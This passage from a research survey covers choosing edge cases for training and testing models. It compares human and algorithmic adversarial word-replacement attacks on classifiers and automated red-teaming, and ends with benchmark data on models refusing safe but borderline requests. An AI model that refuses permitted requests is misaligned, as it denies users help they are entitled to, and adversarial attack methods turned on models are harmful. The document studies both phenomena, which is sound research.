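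On the tumour data, label errors on difficult cases reduced uncertainty sampling's advantage by about 0.8 to 1.3 points more than randomly placed errors did, at six of the eight error rates. On the other two datasets, the placement of errors made no reliable difference. Averaged across budgets, uncertainty sampling's advantage never fell below zero on any of the three datasets, even with 30% of labels wrong.

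Such errors could do harm because uncertainty sampling collects more wrong labels, or because each wrong label near the boundary does more damage. To distinguish these explanations, Uy gave the classifier randomly placed errors at the rate it had encountered when errors were concentrated on difficult cases. Errors on difficult cases did not reliably do more harm than random ones, and on the telescope data they did less at two of the eight rates. If the harm comes from collecting more wrong labels, a simple remedy is to have several people check the labels for difficult cases.

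These results are reassuring about occasional mistakes on hard cases, but they don't cover cases where people split evenly, because Uy's limit of 45% excludes them. The simulation also measured difficulty with a different model from the one being trained, so the simulated errors may not have been near that model's decision boundary.

Uncertainty sampling can carry another risk, even with correct labels. On the telescope data, it improved accuracy by 1.1 points after 120 labels. But when Uy allowed false alarms on only 1% of background events, the classifier detected 3.2 percentage points fewer of the real signals than one trained on random examples. With false alarms allowed on 10%, it detected 9.2 points fewer. Uncertainty sampling selects examples that the model scores near 50%, which may do little to improve decisions at a cut-off far from 50%, such as the one a moderation team uses when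 it removes only near-certain violations.

### Choosing preference data for language models

Developers train language models partly on preferences. A person or another model compares two answers to a prompt and picks the better one. Actively selecting which prompts and pairs of answers to compare can reduce the number of labels needed, but researchers disagree about whether uncertainty is a good guide to which pairs are useful.

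The standard account, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each answer a score r and assumes that the chance of someone preferring the first answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)))

If the scores are equal, P is 0.5. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) builds on the intuition that pairs with nearly equal scores are the most ambiguous and therefore informative to label. Choosing such pairs is uncertainty sampling applied to preferences.

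Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, had more success with pairs of answers that were far apart. For each prompt, they collected answers from 30 open models. A group of small networks estimated the quality of each answer, and the spread of their estimates gave a range of plausible scores. The researchers compared several ways of choosing two answers to send to a large language model for judging.

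An invented example with two pairs of answers shows how two of these methods differ. In the first pair, both answers have an estimated score of 0, and each estimate could be off by 1. In the second pair, the estimates are 3 and 0, and each could be off by 0.5.

| Pair | Lowest plausible P | Highest plausible P | Width of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-tie, uncertain scores | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
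| Large gap, more certain scores | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.10 |

InfoMax selects the pair with the widest range, so it picks the near-tie. Melikidze and colleagues' method, DeltaUCB, selects the pair with the highest plausible P, so it picks the large gap. DeltaUCB and a second new method that also selects large gaps consistently did better than the established methods, including those based on uncertainty. The data selected by the two new methods gave comparable or better results with as little as one-sixth of the labels that fixed selection rules needed.

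The two papers may reach different conclusions because their goals differ. Comparing near-ties helps to estimate the scores precisely, but a language model may improve more from seeing a clearly better answer beside a clearly worse one. Melikidze and colleagues still use uncertainty, since DeltaUCB gives optimistic estimates to answers whose scores are poorly known, but they don't look for the pairs the model is least certain how to rank.

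In *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues found no such savings. They trained four models with up to 7 billion parameters on pairs of answers that the models themselves had just generated. Active selection first chose the prompts with the highest entropy, then the pairs with the largest difference in estimated score. Compared with random selection, it did not consistently increase how often an AI judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's. Each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long as with random selection.

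Active selection did help prevent some bad runs. When the smallest Gemma model was trained on random pairs to become less harmful, its accuracy on general benchmarks fell by an average of 9.6 points with one judge, because the model collapsed in some runs. With actively selected pairs, its accuracy stayed almost unchanged. The differences were much smaller for the larger Llama model and a small Qwen model.

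Melikidze and colleagues may have seen large savings, and Oh and colleagues none, because their answers came from different sources. Thirty different models will often produce both good and bad answers to a prompt, so a selection method has something to choose between, while several answers from one model are likely to be more alike. Oh and colleagues suggest that random pairs work well because a model's own answers are already well suited to training. They tested only one selection method, and neither team used human judges in its main experiments.

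Oh and colleagues' method also seems unlikely to target the right kind of uncertainty. Its entropy formula adds up the improbability of every token in an answer, so a prompt that invites long or varied answers scores highly even if people would easily agree on the best one. The second step then favours the pairs of answers the model ranks most confidently. However, *CoAct* (2026) credits the same earlier work, by Muldrew and colleagues, with a method that selects the pairs the model is least certain how to rank. Studies of "active preference learning" can therefore test opposite rules for selecting pairs.

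### Choosing examples for a prompt

A language model can also learn from a few labelled examples in its prompt, without further training. *EDGELM* (Omidvartehrani, Daviran and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds of edge case as prompt examples. Its method, EdgeLM, chooses examples for tasks such as finding errors in tables or deciding whether two records describe the same product.

For each new question, EdgeLM looks for similar questions in a labelled collection. Its "data edge" consists of similar questions with different correct answers, which show where the true boundary is. Its "model edge" consists of similar questions that the model got wrong when it had no examples. For these, the prompt shows the model's wrong answer and the correct one. Neither selection depends on the model's uncertainty, and EdgeLM does not record how confident the model was in its errors.

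The researchers tested five language models on 15 datasets, usually with five examples in the prompt. The full method was best or close to best in nearly every combination of model and task. The table shows F1 scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, for Llama 3.1 8B when all the examples in a prompt were of one kind.

| Task | Random examples | Most similar examples | Data edge only | Model edge only | Both |
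|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding errors in tables | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Matching records | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Matching columns | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| Filling in missing values | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Spotting anomalies | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.98 |

Omidvartehrani and colleagues compare each kind with random examples and conclude that both are effective alone. But the data edge did no better than choosing the most similar examples, so its gain over random choice seems to come from similarity, with the change of label adding little or nothing. This may be because the method departs from the most similar examples only when they don't already include the different answers found nearby.

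Examples the model had got wrong helped more than similar examples on three of the five tasks and less on the other two. Combining the two kinds gave the best score on every task, most clearly for anomalies. Some of the benefit may come from showing the model its wrong answers, which were not included with the random or similar examples. Testing the same examples without the wrong answers would separate this effect from that of the examples themselves.

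EdgeLM needs a labelled collection to choose from, so it does not reduce the amount of labelling. To find the errors, it also has to run the model on the whole collection, which was up to 2,000 examples per dataset in these tests. A policy writer could find similar cases with different answers by reading the rules, but could not find the model's errors that way.

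## Test cases written by people compared with test cases generated by models

A team without a labelled collection has to write new cases, and language models can write them for a small fraction of what people charge. If generated cases were as valid and as hard as human-written ones, teams would have much less reason to ask people for edge cases.

A fair comparison has four requirements. Both sides should try to fool the same model. They should make similar numbers of attempts, since a program that tries 100,000 versions of a post will usually find more failures than a person who tries ten. They should have the same access to the model's answers, because a writer who sees them can discard every case the model gets right. Finally, other people should check the cases, because the easiest way to change a model's answer is to change the correct answer, and then the model hasn't made a mistake.

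None of the comparisons below meets all four conditions, and none reports how uncertain the target model was about the finished cases. The way each team collected its cases still gives some clues.

### Replacing single words

*Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) comes closest to a fair comparison of people and algorithms. In the study, 43 Mechanical Turk workers tried to make a RoBERTa classifier mistake positive film reviews for negative ones, or the reverse. They could only replace single words and were told to preserve the meaning and grammar. After each change, they saw how the classifier's confidence had moved, and colours marked the words that affected it most. Four published algorithms then attacked the same classifier using the same 170 reviews, also by replacing words. Other people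 rated the sentiment of the altered reviews.

| Method | Changed the classifier's answer | Share of those that kept their sentiment | Both | Average queries to the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 49% | 58% | 28% | 11 |
| Genetic | 38% | 86% | 33% | 3,558 |
| BAE | 43% | 82% | 35% | 293 |
| TextFooler | 99% | 93% | 92% | 515 |
| SememePSO | 100% | 82% | 82% | 140,956 |

The "both" column is the product of the two columns before it. It is approximate because the researchers left out texts with an exactly neutral average rating. People changed the classifier's answer more often than two of the algorithms did, but they rank last when validity is also counted. They scored slightly below Genetic and BAE, a difference that could be due to chance, and far below TextFooler and SememePSO.

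One possible reason that workers' edits sometimes changed a text's sentiment is that the words that most affect a sentiment classifier often also convey the reviewer's opinion. When the edits failed to change the classifier's answer, 90% of the texts kept their sentiment. TextFooler automatically checks that its replacements are similar in meaning, whereas workers were only instructed to preserve the meaning.

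The workers needed fewer attempts, but their advantage is smaller than the table shows. To produce the coloured highlighting, the system tested the classifier with each word removed, and Mozes and colleagues did not count those queries. Counting them adds about 200 queries for a 200-word review, which brings the workers' total close to BAE's. Workers also took 111 minutes on average to edit four reviews, though times varied widely.

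In this study, both people's and algorithms' cases were probably near the decision boundary. For each person's successful attempt, the researchers analysed the first version that changed the classifier's answer, and the algorithms also stopped once they succeeded. Stopping there tends to leave a case just past the boundary, although changing one word can sometimes move a probability a long way. But in Beat the Machine, workers earned more for finding errors the model made confidently, and they found many. How close people's cases are to the boundary therefore depends partly on when the rules let them stop.

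Restricting people to single words made the comparison fairer but the task harder for them. When the same workers wrote whole reviews to fool the classifier, 80% of their attempts succeeded. The study does not analyse whether those reviews were valid.

### Which failures people and programs find

In automated red-teaming, a program generates many attacks and checks which of them work. To decide whether the program can replace people, a team needs to know how many kinds of failure each finds (coverage), how varied their cases are, and how much the two sets of failures overlap, as well as the program's success rate.

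In the film review study, SememePSO changed the classifier's answer on every review, so people found no vulnerable review that it missed. But a program that only replaces words cannot find a failure that depends on a new topic or an unusual argument, and the contest gave people no chance to look for such failures.

In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) covered more kinds of attack, running eight automatic attacks on models for five language tasks. They then removed examples that failed to fool other models, changed too much of the text or did not pass human checks. Depending on the task, this filtering lowered the attacks' average success rate from 42–71% to 2–7%.

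Automatic checks removed 60% to 80% of the generated examples before anyone read them. People rejected between 45% and 70% of the rest, which is still a high rate. The researchers conclude that around 90% of the generated examples change the original meaning or mislead people, but this overstates the problem because nobody read the examples that the automatic checks removed.

In *Adversarial GLUE*, TextFooler's success rate on single sentences from film reviews fell from 95% to 9% after the checks, but in the study by Mozes and colleagues, 93% of its successes kept their sentiment. *Adversarial GLUE* used automatic checks and also required at least four of five people to choose the original label, whereas Mozes and colleagues only required the average rating to be on the correct side of neutral. Changing several words can also alter the sentiment of a single sentence more easily than that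 of a long review. An algorithm's lead over people can therefore depend on how strict the validity check is.

The finished collection also includes cases that people created for earlier projects. Wang, Xu and colleagues report that models did worst on these. The clearest example is Adversarial NLI, on which six standard language models were 13% to 27% accurate, compared with 32% to 75% on the various kinds of automatic word replacement.

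This evidence for human writers is weaker than it looks. The Adversarial NLI figures cover one task, while the word replacement figures are averages over five. Some of the other "human-crafted" cases came from templates or rules written by experts, and one model, T5, did better on one of those sets than on any kind of word replacement. The tests also used models from 2021 or earlier, so they cannot show whether human red-teamers find failures in current chat assistants that automated methods miss.

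A team that runs both kinds of red-teaming on one system can use the overlap to estimate how many kinds of failure neither has found. Suppose people find 30 kinds, a program finds 40, and 12 are found by both. The program found 12 of the people's 30, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all kinds of failure, there are about 100 in total. The two searches together found 58, so about 42 are still unknown. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by counting how many marked animals they catch again. The estimate assumes that the two searches are independent. If both mainly find the obvious failures, the true total is higher than the estimate, and if they search in different places, it is lower.

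### Reading questions written by a language model

Test writers usually start from a description of what the test should measure, without a particular error in mind. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) used GPT-4-Turbo to write new versions of two reading tests that people had created. CondaQA's questions are about what follows from a negated statement in a passage, and DROP's questions require counting, comparing or calculating.

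The instructions written for human workers produced few valid questions. Gill and colleagues rewrote them over several rounds, then had the model produce eight questions for each passage and kept the first to pass a series of automatic checks. One of the researchers judged 73% of the resulting CondaQA questions and 89% of the DROP questions valid.

Sixteen language-processing researchers then compared human-written and generated versions without knowing which was which. They preferred the generated questions slightly more often on both tests. Gill and colleagues think this is because the generated versions were simpler and followed the guidelines more closely.

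Generating the questions cost far less than paying people to write them, but the team still spent $1,744 on human answers to check which questions were unambiguous. The table shows how five models scored on the human-written and generated questions. CondaQA scores are the percentage of correct answers, and DROP scores give partial credit for overlapping words.

| Model | CondaQA: human | CondaQA: generated | Gap | DROP: human | DROP: generated | Gap |
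|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo (the generator) | 76.7 | 79.7 | 3.0 | 59.3 | 81.8 | 22.5 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 14.3 | 61.7 | 84.8 | 23.1 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 10.7 | 74.3 | 90.9 | 16.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 0.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 | 24.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | 5.6 | 57.9 | 75.8 | 17.9 |

Every model did better on the generated questions. Gill and colleagues conclude that difficulty is the main problem with generated tests, and that people are still needed for corner cases and complex scenarios.

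The DROP result depends heavily on the choice of human-written questions. Gill and colleagues used questions that other researchers had selected and edited for a harder version of the test. GPT-4o scored 61.7 on these but 83.1 on 1,000 questions from the full DROP test set. The generated questions were only 1.7 points easier than that larger sample. Gill and colleagues ruled out a software error and the share of numerical answers as explanations for the low score.

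People also had an advantage when they wrote the DROP questions, because the original project accepted a question only if BiDAF, an older model, could not answer it. GPT-4-Turbo wrote its questions without this test, so access to a model's answers may explain part of the gap.

CondaQA is a better comparison in this respect, but its gaps are smaller and less certain. With only 59 generated questions, each score has a margin of error of about 10 points. Faulty human questions could also explain part of the gap, because the researchers screened the generated questions for validity and agreement but took the human questions' answers from the original dataset. People score 91.9% on CondaQA, so up to 8% of its questions may have answers that careful readers would dispute, compared with an average gap of 6.8 points across the five models.

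Length is another possible explanation. The human-written CondaQA questions averaged 27 words, and the generated ones averaged 18. Nobody tested whether this matters by shortening the human-written questions or lengthening the generated ones.

A model may also avoid writing questions that are difficult for it. If GPT-4-Turbo avoided only its own weaknesses, it should have gained more from the generated questions than the other models did. Its gap was the second smallest on CondaQA and the third largest on DROP, so these scores show no sign of such an advantage.

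The generator could still have avoided blind spots that all five models share. Its automatic checks also used a language model, which may have rejected questions that such models have trouble interpreting. Gill and colleagues raise the related possibility that breaking the writing task into small steps made the questions more valid but also easier.

On a stricter measure, OpenAI's models may have an advantage on generated test cases. This measure gave a model credit for a CondaQA question only if it answered correctly for the original passage and three edited versions. The three OpenAI models scored 6 to 11 points higher on the generated sets than on the human-written ones, while Qwen scored 1 point lower and Llama 15 points lower. But there were only 44 generated sets, so even a 15-point difference could be chance.

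All five models date from 2024 or early 2025, so a current model might write harder questions. Scores on the target models alone would not show this. AdvScore, for example, also accounts for how well skilled people do.

### Asking a model for hard questions

A team could ask the generator for harder questions, but this works only if the model can identify hard questions. Two studies from 2026 tested whether language models can estimate how hard exam questions are for students.

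In *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) used reading and writing questions from a college admissions test that were already classified as easy, medium or hard. Of the 65 hard questions in the test sample, GPT-4.1 correctly labelled 28 as hard, GPT-5.4 labelled three and GPT-5 labelled none. GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 each labelled 37 of the 65 as easy.

Brant, Kühn and Pang (2026), in *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs*, found the same bias on 1,031 questions from Brazil's national school-leaving exam. They placed each question on a scale from 1 to 10 based on how students had performed. All ten models underestimated difficulty, most by about one point and o3 by about three. Always guessing the average difficulty would have given a smaller typical error than any model's best result.

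Wang, Jiao and colleagues suggest that the strongest models suffer from a "curse of knowledge", in which someone who finds a question easy cannot tell that others will struggle. Some of their results support this. GPT-5's difficulty ratings matched the real levels better when it used minimal reasoning than when it used more. Prompting it to answer as a weak student also raised its agreement score from 0.14 to 0.43, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Many other models gained little or nothing from that prompt.

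This bias would make generated questions too hard, so it does not explain why they would be too easy. If o3 rates every question three points too low, a request for a question at level 7 would produce one that is really at level 10 for students. A constant error is also simple to correct. In the study by Brant and colleagues, adding a fixed number to o3's ratings roughly halved its typical error.

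Ranking questions in the wrong order is a bigger problem, because no fixed correction can repair it. With each model's best prompt, the rank correlation between its ratings and the real difficulty was only 0.10 to 0.37. Suppose a team generates 1,000 questions and keeps the 100 that a model rates hardest. If ratings and difficulty follow a two-dimensional bell curve with a rank correlation of 0.35, the average difficulty of those 100 will be at about the 74th percentile of all 1,000, compared with the 96th if the ratings were perfect.

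Neither study asked models to write questions, and a model might be better at writing a hard question than at recognising one. Both also measured difficulty for students, which only partly matches difficulty for a model. On the Brazilian mathematics questions, for example, students did better when a question came with a figure or table. The models, which had only a written description of these figures, gave about the same ratings with or without one.

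A model's measured uncertainty may also help predict how difficult people find a question. Wang, Jiao and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zotos and colleagues in which uncertainty measurements from nine open models improved predictions of how many people would answer a reading question correctly.

### Keeping only the cases a model gets wrong

The usual way to make a test harder is to run a model on every candidate question and remove the ones it answers correctly. This works for questions from any source. The writing assistants in the earlier training trials similarly suggested questions that a model had got wrong.

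Phang and colleagues studied a more elaborate filter called AFLite on four language tests, running it with each of 18 models in turn. AFLite trains many small classifiers on the model's internal representation of the questions, each on a different random part of the training data. It removes every test question that more than a set share of the classifiers get right, then repeats the process on the remaining questions.

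The filter made the tests much harder. On the sentence-pair test MNLI, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. No model scored above 45% after filtering with one of the strongest models, and guessing would give about 33%.

AFLite also kept questions that people disagreed about. Five people had labelled each question in MNLI and SNLI. They agreed strongly on the questions that AFLite removed in its first round. They agreed less on the questions that remained, and less still as the filtering model became stronger.

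To see why stronger filters would have this effect, suppose 50 of 1,000 questions are ambiguous or mislabelled, and any model matches the official answer on half of those.

| Filtering model's accuracy on clear questions | Clear questions left | Faulty questions left | Share of the filtered test that is faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95 | 25 | 21% |
| 98% | 19 | 25 | 57% |

As models improve, they answer more of the clear questions correctly, but the faulty ones remain among their errors. *Defuse* (2021) reports a similar but weaker pattern in images. People agreed slightly less about pictures of digits generated from regions that a classifier got wrong than about other generated pictures.

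Phang and colleagues could not tell whether their low-agreement questions were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. They point out that such questions can be useful if researchers compare the model with the full spread of human labels.

The choice of filter also changed which models looked best. A model usually fell several places in the ranking, and never rose, when its own pretrained version was the filter. Rankings also changed when the filter was an unrelated model, partly because scores on the hardest filtered tests were all close together. A filtered test therefore reflects the filter model's weaknesses as well as difficulties that many models share.

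Filtering questions by how often models answer them correctly does not select for uncertainty either. With a cut-off of 75%, AFLite keeps a question that half of its small classifiers get right, which shows disagreement. It also keeps a question that they all get wrong, which may be a confident error they share. A researcher could separate these cases by keeping the scores the filter already calculates.

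Humanity's Last Exam also used models to filter its questions. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had experts review all 2,500 questions. The experts accepted 668 without changes, repaired 1,143 and could not settle the other 689. Eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on the revised exam, on average. The models gained 30 to 40 points on questions whose wording or official answer had been wrong.

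Many apparent failures were therefore faults in the exam. The reviewers accepted 668 questions, but the other 73% were not necessarily wrong, because the reviewers set aside anything they could not confirm. Models' answers also helped to identify suspect questions, and models could propose repairs, so some official answers may have moved closer to the answers models tend to give. Zhai and colleagues did not compare the final questions with those the original filter had rejected, so it is unclear how many of the faults the filter caused.

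A defensible answer can count as an error, as in a physics question about metal fatigue that requires an assumption about the maximum number of load cycles. The official answer assumes ten million, but *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) notes that one million is equally standard. The researchers dropped this question and ten others from the 90 they had selected from the exam, in some cases because more than one answer was defensible.

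Filters can also improve validity if they test for it. *PADMÉ* (2026) generates pairs of outputs for testing models that evaluate AI agents, and labels the better output in each pair. The labels matched the majority of human judges 73.3% of the time before filters removed doubtful pairs, and 84.6% afterward. The judges' average confidence rose by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 2, so the filters had not simply kept the easy pairs.

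## Edge cases chosen by policy writers

Policy writers add hard cases to documents that both people and models may have to follow. In a labelling guide, these cases usually come from practice. *Co-DETECT* (2025) describes how experts draft a guide, label some data or have others label it, and then add rules for the difficult cases they find. Content policies for classifiers and developers' specifications of model behaviour also include worked examples. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) quotes an OpenAI example in which a small shop's owner asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. OpenAI expects its models to answer, although a thief could ask the same question.

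### Settling a rule and correcting a model

Policy writers can use an edge case to settle what a rule means or to correct a model that misapplies it. A case that works well for one purpose may be a poor choice for the other.

Suppose a policy forbids threats, and the moderation team disagrees about the comment "someone should slap him". The classifier gives it a 99% probability of violating the policy. This does not settle the dispute, because the classifier learned from people who may have read the rule differently. If the team allows the comment, the classifier is confidently wrong and needs correcting. If the team removes it, the classifier needs no correction, but the ruling still belongs in the policy because annotators, appeals staff and the next classifier all depend on it. In both cases, the team writes the case down because people disagree about it, however certain the model is.

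By contrast, everyone on the team may agree that a newly coined slur violates the policy, while the classifier gives it a 50% probability of being a violation. Because the rule is already clear to the team, the example is useful only for training the classifier.

| Do people agree on the answer? | The model's answer | What an example adds |
|---|---|---|
| No | confident | settles the rule, and may reveal a confident error |
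| No | uncertain | settles the rule and gives the model an answer to learn |
| Yes | confident and wrong | corrects the model |
| Yes | uncertain | corrects or steadies the model |
| Yes | confident and right | little |

Settling a rule can also make contested cases more useful for training. Once a ruling fixes the answer for all comments of one kind, annotators can label them consistently and a model can learn the pattern, so uncertainty that looked aleatoric becomes epistemic.

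Settling disputes and correcting the model's errors are competing uses for a policy's examples when space is short. If a policy has room for only six examples and all six settle rare disputes, they do nothing about a common error under a clear rule. A team that can retrain its model can put thousands of corrections into the training data and use the policy's examples to settle disputes. A team that controls the model only through the policy's text has to divide the examples between both uses, and it can't do that well without checking the model's answers.

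No published study appears to have asked policy writers to choose hard cases and then measured a model's uncertainty about them. Researchers have instead had models find cases for experts to decide, compared several models' answers, and tested models on borderline requests that other researchers wrote or generated.

### When a model finds the cases and experts decide them

In *Co-DETECT*, an expert supplies a draft guide and 500 to 1,000 texts.

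1. GPT-4.1 labels every text and states its confidence. When its confidence is low, it also writes a rule of the form "when this kind of case arises, do this".
2. A program groups similar cases into clusters of 10 to 20. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, writes a broader description and rule for each cluster, since a rule based on one text may be too specific to apply to others.
3. DeepSeek-R1 merges rules that overlap.
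4. The expert chooses which rules to add to the guide and can edit them. GPT-4.1 then labels the texts again.

Ten people, five of whom had co-written the paper, tried the system for about 45 minutes each on data from their own fields. Eight normally looked for edge cases by reading through part of their data. Six agreed that the system clearly identified relevant cases, nine thought it might help them find new ones, and four worried that it had missed some. Three participants checked a sample of 41 texts and found that 33 fitted the suggested descriptions.

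The study does not report how many suggested rules the experts accepted, edited or rejected. One participant called the rules "clear, realistic, and concise" and said this informed the decision to accept or reject them.

Seven of the ten experts already knew of edge cases in their data. Checking whether GPT-4.1 had low confidence on those cases would have come close to the missing comparison between experts' choices and a model's uncertainty. The researchers say that checking whether the system finds cases experts already know would be valuable, but they report no results.

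They did test whether the expanded guides improved GPT-4.1's own labelling. The table shows the F1 scores.

| Task | Original guide | After one round |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.214 | 0.252 |
| Positive emotions | 0.030 | 0.330 |
| Negative emotions | 0.282 | 0.305 |

The large gain on positive emotions is better evidence that the original guide was incomplete than that adding difficult cases helps. GPT-4.1 had rarely recognised positive emotions that the guide did not mention, so adding almost any sensible list might have helped. The other two gains were small. The test also didn't compare the additions with rules that experts had written after searching by hand, so it can't show whether the model's low-confidence cases were the best ones to add.

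Selecting cases by low confidence also misses the errors a model makes with high confidence. The researchers warn that rules based on a model's confidence may reinforce its biases, and advise adding only rules that experts have verified.

*Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Krause and Chang, 2025) describes a Google method that selects ads for expert review using the model's labels instead of its stated confidence. A language model, given only a prompt, first sorts ads into clickbait and benign. A program then clusters the two groups separately. Where a clickbait cluster overlaps a benign one, the program finds ads that are close neighbours but have opposite labels, and sends these pairs to experts. If the experts can't review them all, the program prioritises pairs that cover more of the range of ads.

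The team fine-tunes the model on some of the experts' labels, tests it on the rest, and repeats both steps until the model's labels match the experts' as closely as the experts' labels match each other, or until the model stops improving.

When a model gives two similar ads opposite labels, the pair shows roughly where the decision boundary is, but not how uncertain the model is. The model could be confident about both ads and wrong about one. The method can therefore find some confident errors that uncertainty sampling would skip, provided the model labels a similar ad differently.

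Krause and Chang measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases two raters agree on, and pₑ is the share they would agree on by chance. The correction matters when violations are rare. Two raters who each flag a random 5% of ads will agree on 90.5% of them, but their kappa is 0.

The table compares models trained on about 100,000 crowdsourced labels with models trained on about 250 to 450 expert labels.

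| Model size | Task | Kappa with crowd labels | Kappa with expert labels | Kappa between experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 billion parameters | simpler | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| 1.8 billion parameters | more complex | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.78 |
| 3.25 billion parameters | simpler | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| 3.25 billion parameters | more complex | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.78 |

The smaller model did no better with the expert labels, although it needed at least 200 times fewer labels. The larger model's agreement with experts rose by 55–65%. The 10,000-fold reduction in the title refers to larger models in production, for which Krause and Chang give no agreement figures.

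The choice of cases may not explain much of the gain, because two other things changed. The experts' labels were more reliable, since the crowd's labels had a kappa of only 0.59 with the experts on the simpler task and 0.41 on the more complex one. Krause and Chang report that labels need a kappa above 0.8 to beat crowdsourced data reliably. The expert sets also contained about 40% violations, compared with 5% in the crowd sets. Having the same experts label a random sample with the same share of violations would isolate the effect of choosing cases near the boundary. The test cases came from the same selection process, so the scores describe performance on confusing ads, which may differ from performance on ordinary ones.

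Agreement between experts helps distinguish labels that settle a rule from labels that correct the model. If both experts flag 40% of the ads, a kappa of about 0.8 means they agree on roughly nine in ten. So the policy was mostly clear to experts on the ads that confused the model, and most of their labels corrected the model. Only the tenth or so on which they disagreed would be obvious candidates for a new ruling.

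### Whether disagreement between models reveals gaps in the rules

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for gaps in specifications by finding requests that models handled differently. They started with 3,307 values, such as "diplomatic cooperation", that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. They drew 150,000 random pairs and had language models write requests that set one value against the other. In one request, a user wants a paragraph with no caveats promising the board that a move to the cloud will halve IT costs.

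Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. The researchers scored each answer on two values, from 0 (strongly opposed the value) to 6 (strongly favoured it). They measured disagreement as the larger of the two values' standard deviations. Of about 300,000 distinct requests, more than 70,000 produced substantial disagreement across most of the models.

Three of the twelve models then judged whether the answers from the five OpenAI models complied with OpenAI's Model Spec. One judge, o3, was also one of the five. By majority vote, the judges failed all five answers on 9.7% of the requests with the most disagreement and 0.7% of those with the least. Zhang and colleagues reason that if the rules are clear and the answers vary widely, at least one answer should comply. When none does, the rules may conflict. For example, refusing a request for risky information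 can violate the principle of assuming good intentions, while answering it can violate a safety rule.

The 9.7% is uncertain because the judges often disagreed. Their agreement, measured by a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.42. Counting an answer as a failure if any judge objected raised the figure to 49.4%. In one case, a user asked for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change. One judge accepted the answer because it contained nothing false, while another objected to the omissions. Zhang and colleagues suggest using such disagreements to find where a specification needs clearer definitions, more examples or explicit coverage of edge cases.

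For about 90% of the requests that caused the most disagreement, at least one model complied, as judged by majority vote. Many of these requests may show that some models need correcting, or that the rules allow several answers. When a user asked how to build tools for self-defence, all five models refused to explain how to make a gun and passed the check, but only some suggested safer alternatives. The Spec did not distinguish these more helpful refusals from the rest.

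Disagreement between models is also a poor measure of one model's uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues relate their measure to query by committee, but a committee is supposed to contain models that fit the same data about equally well. The twelve models had different training and came from companies with different rules. Claude models more often favoured ethical responsibility and OpenAI's models favoured efficiency, so a split between them may reflect two consistent preferences. The five OpenAI models make a better committee because OpenAI trained them to follow the same Spec, but they still differ in size and training.

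Like the entropy of several models' averaged prediction, the spread of scores combines variation within each model and differences between models. Suppose six models give answers that score either 1 or 5. The variance is all within models if each model is equally likely to give either kind of answer, and all between models if three always score 1 and the other three always score 5. With one answer from each model, the standard deviation of the scores would usually be close to 2 in both cases, well above the researchers' threshold of 1.5. A team has to send the same request to each model several times to tell the two cases apart.

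Models can also agree when the rules are unclear. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues argue that this violates the Spec's principle of presenting views from across the spectrum of opinion, citing its example of helping a tobacco company with a business plan without moralising. The comparison is debatable, since a business plan does not require false claims about health and the Spec also calls for factual accuracy. A policy writer might want to add the vaccine case for that reason. A search for disagreement among these models would miss it, but a person can find it by comparing two parts of the document.

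### Whether models waver on borderline requests

Collections of borderline requests test more directly whether models are uncertain where people expect them to be. For *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 safe requests that resemble unsafe ones, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program). They then made small edits to create 200 unsafe requests, such as how to kill a person. Each pair straddles the true boundary between safe and unsafe, but the researchers wanted the safe requests to be clearly safe, so a policy writer would not need to settle them.

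Cui and colleagues generated 80,000 requests for *OR-Bench* by having a language model rewrite harmful prompts as safe ones that models might still refuse. Three other models voted on whether each result was safe. The researchers then built a hard subset of about 1,000 requests that at least three leading models refused.

For *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) sent both sets to six models in August 2026. The table shows how often each model refused.

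| Model | XSTest, safe requests | OR-Bench, hard subset |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 6.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 9.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 25.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 7.0% |

For Opus 5, a separate filter also blocked 17.4% of the OR-Bench requests and 1.2% of those from XSTest.

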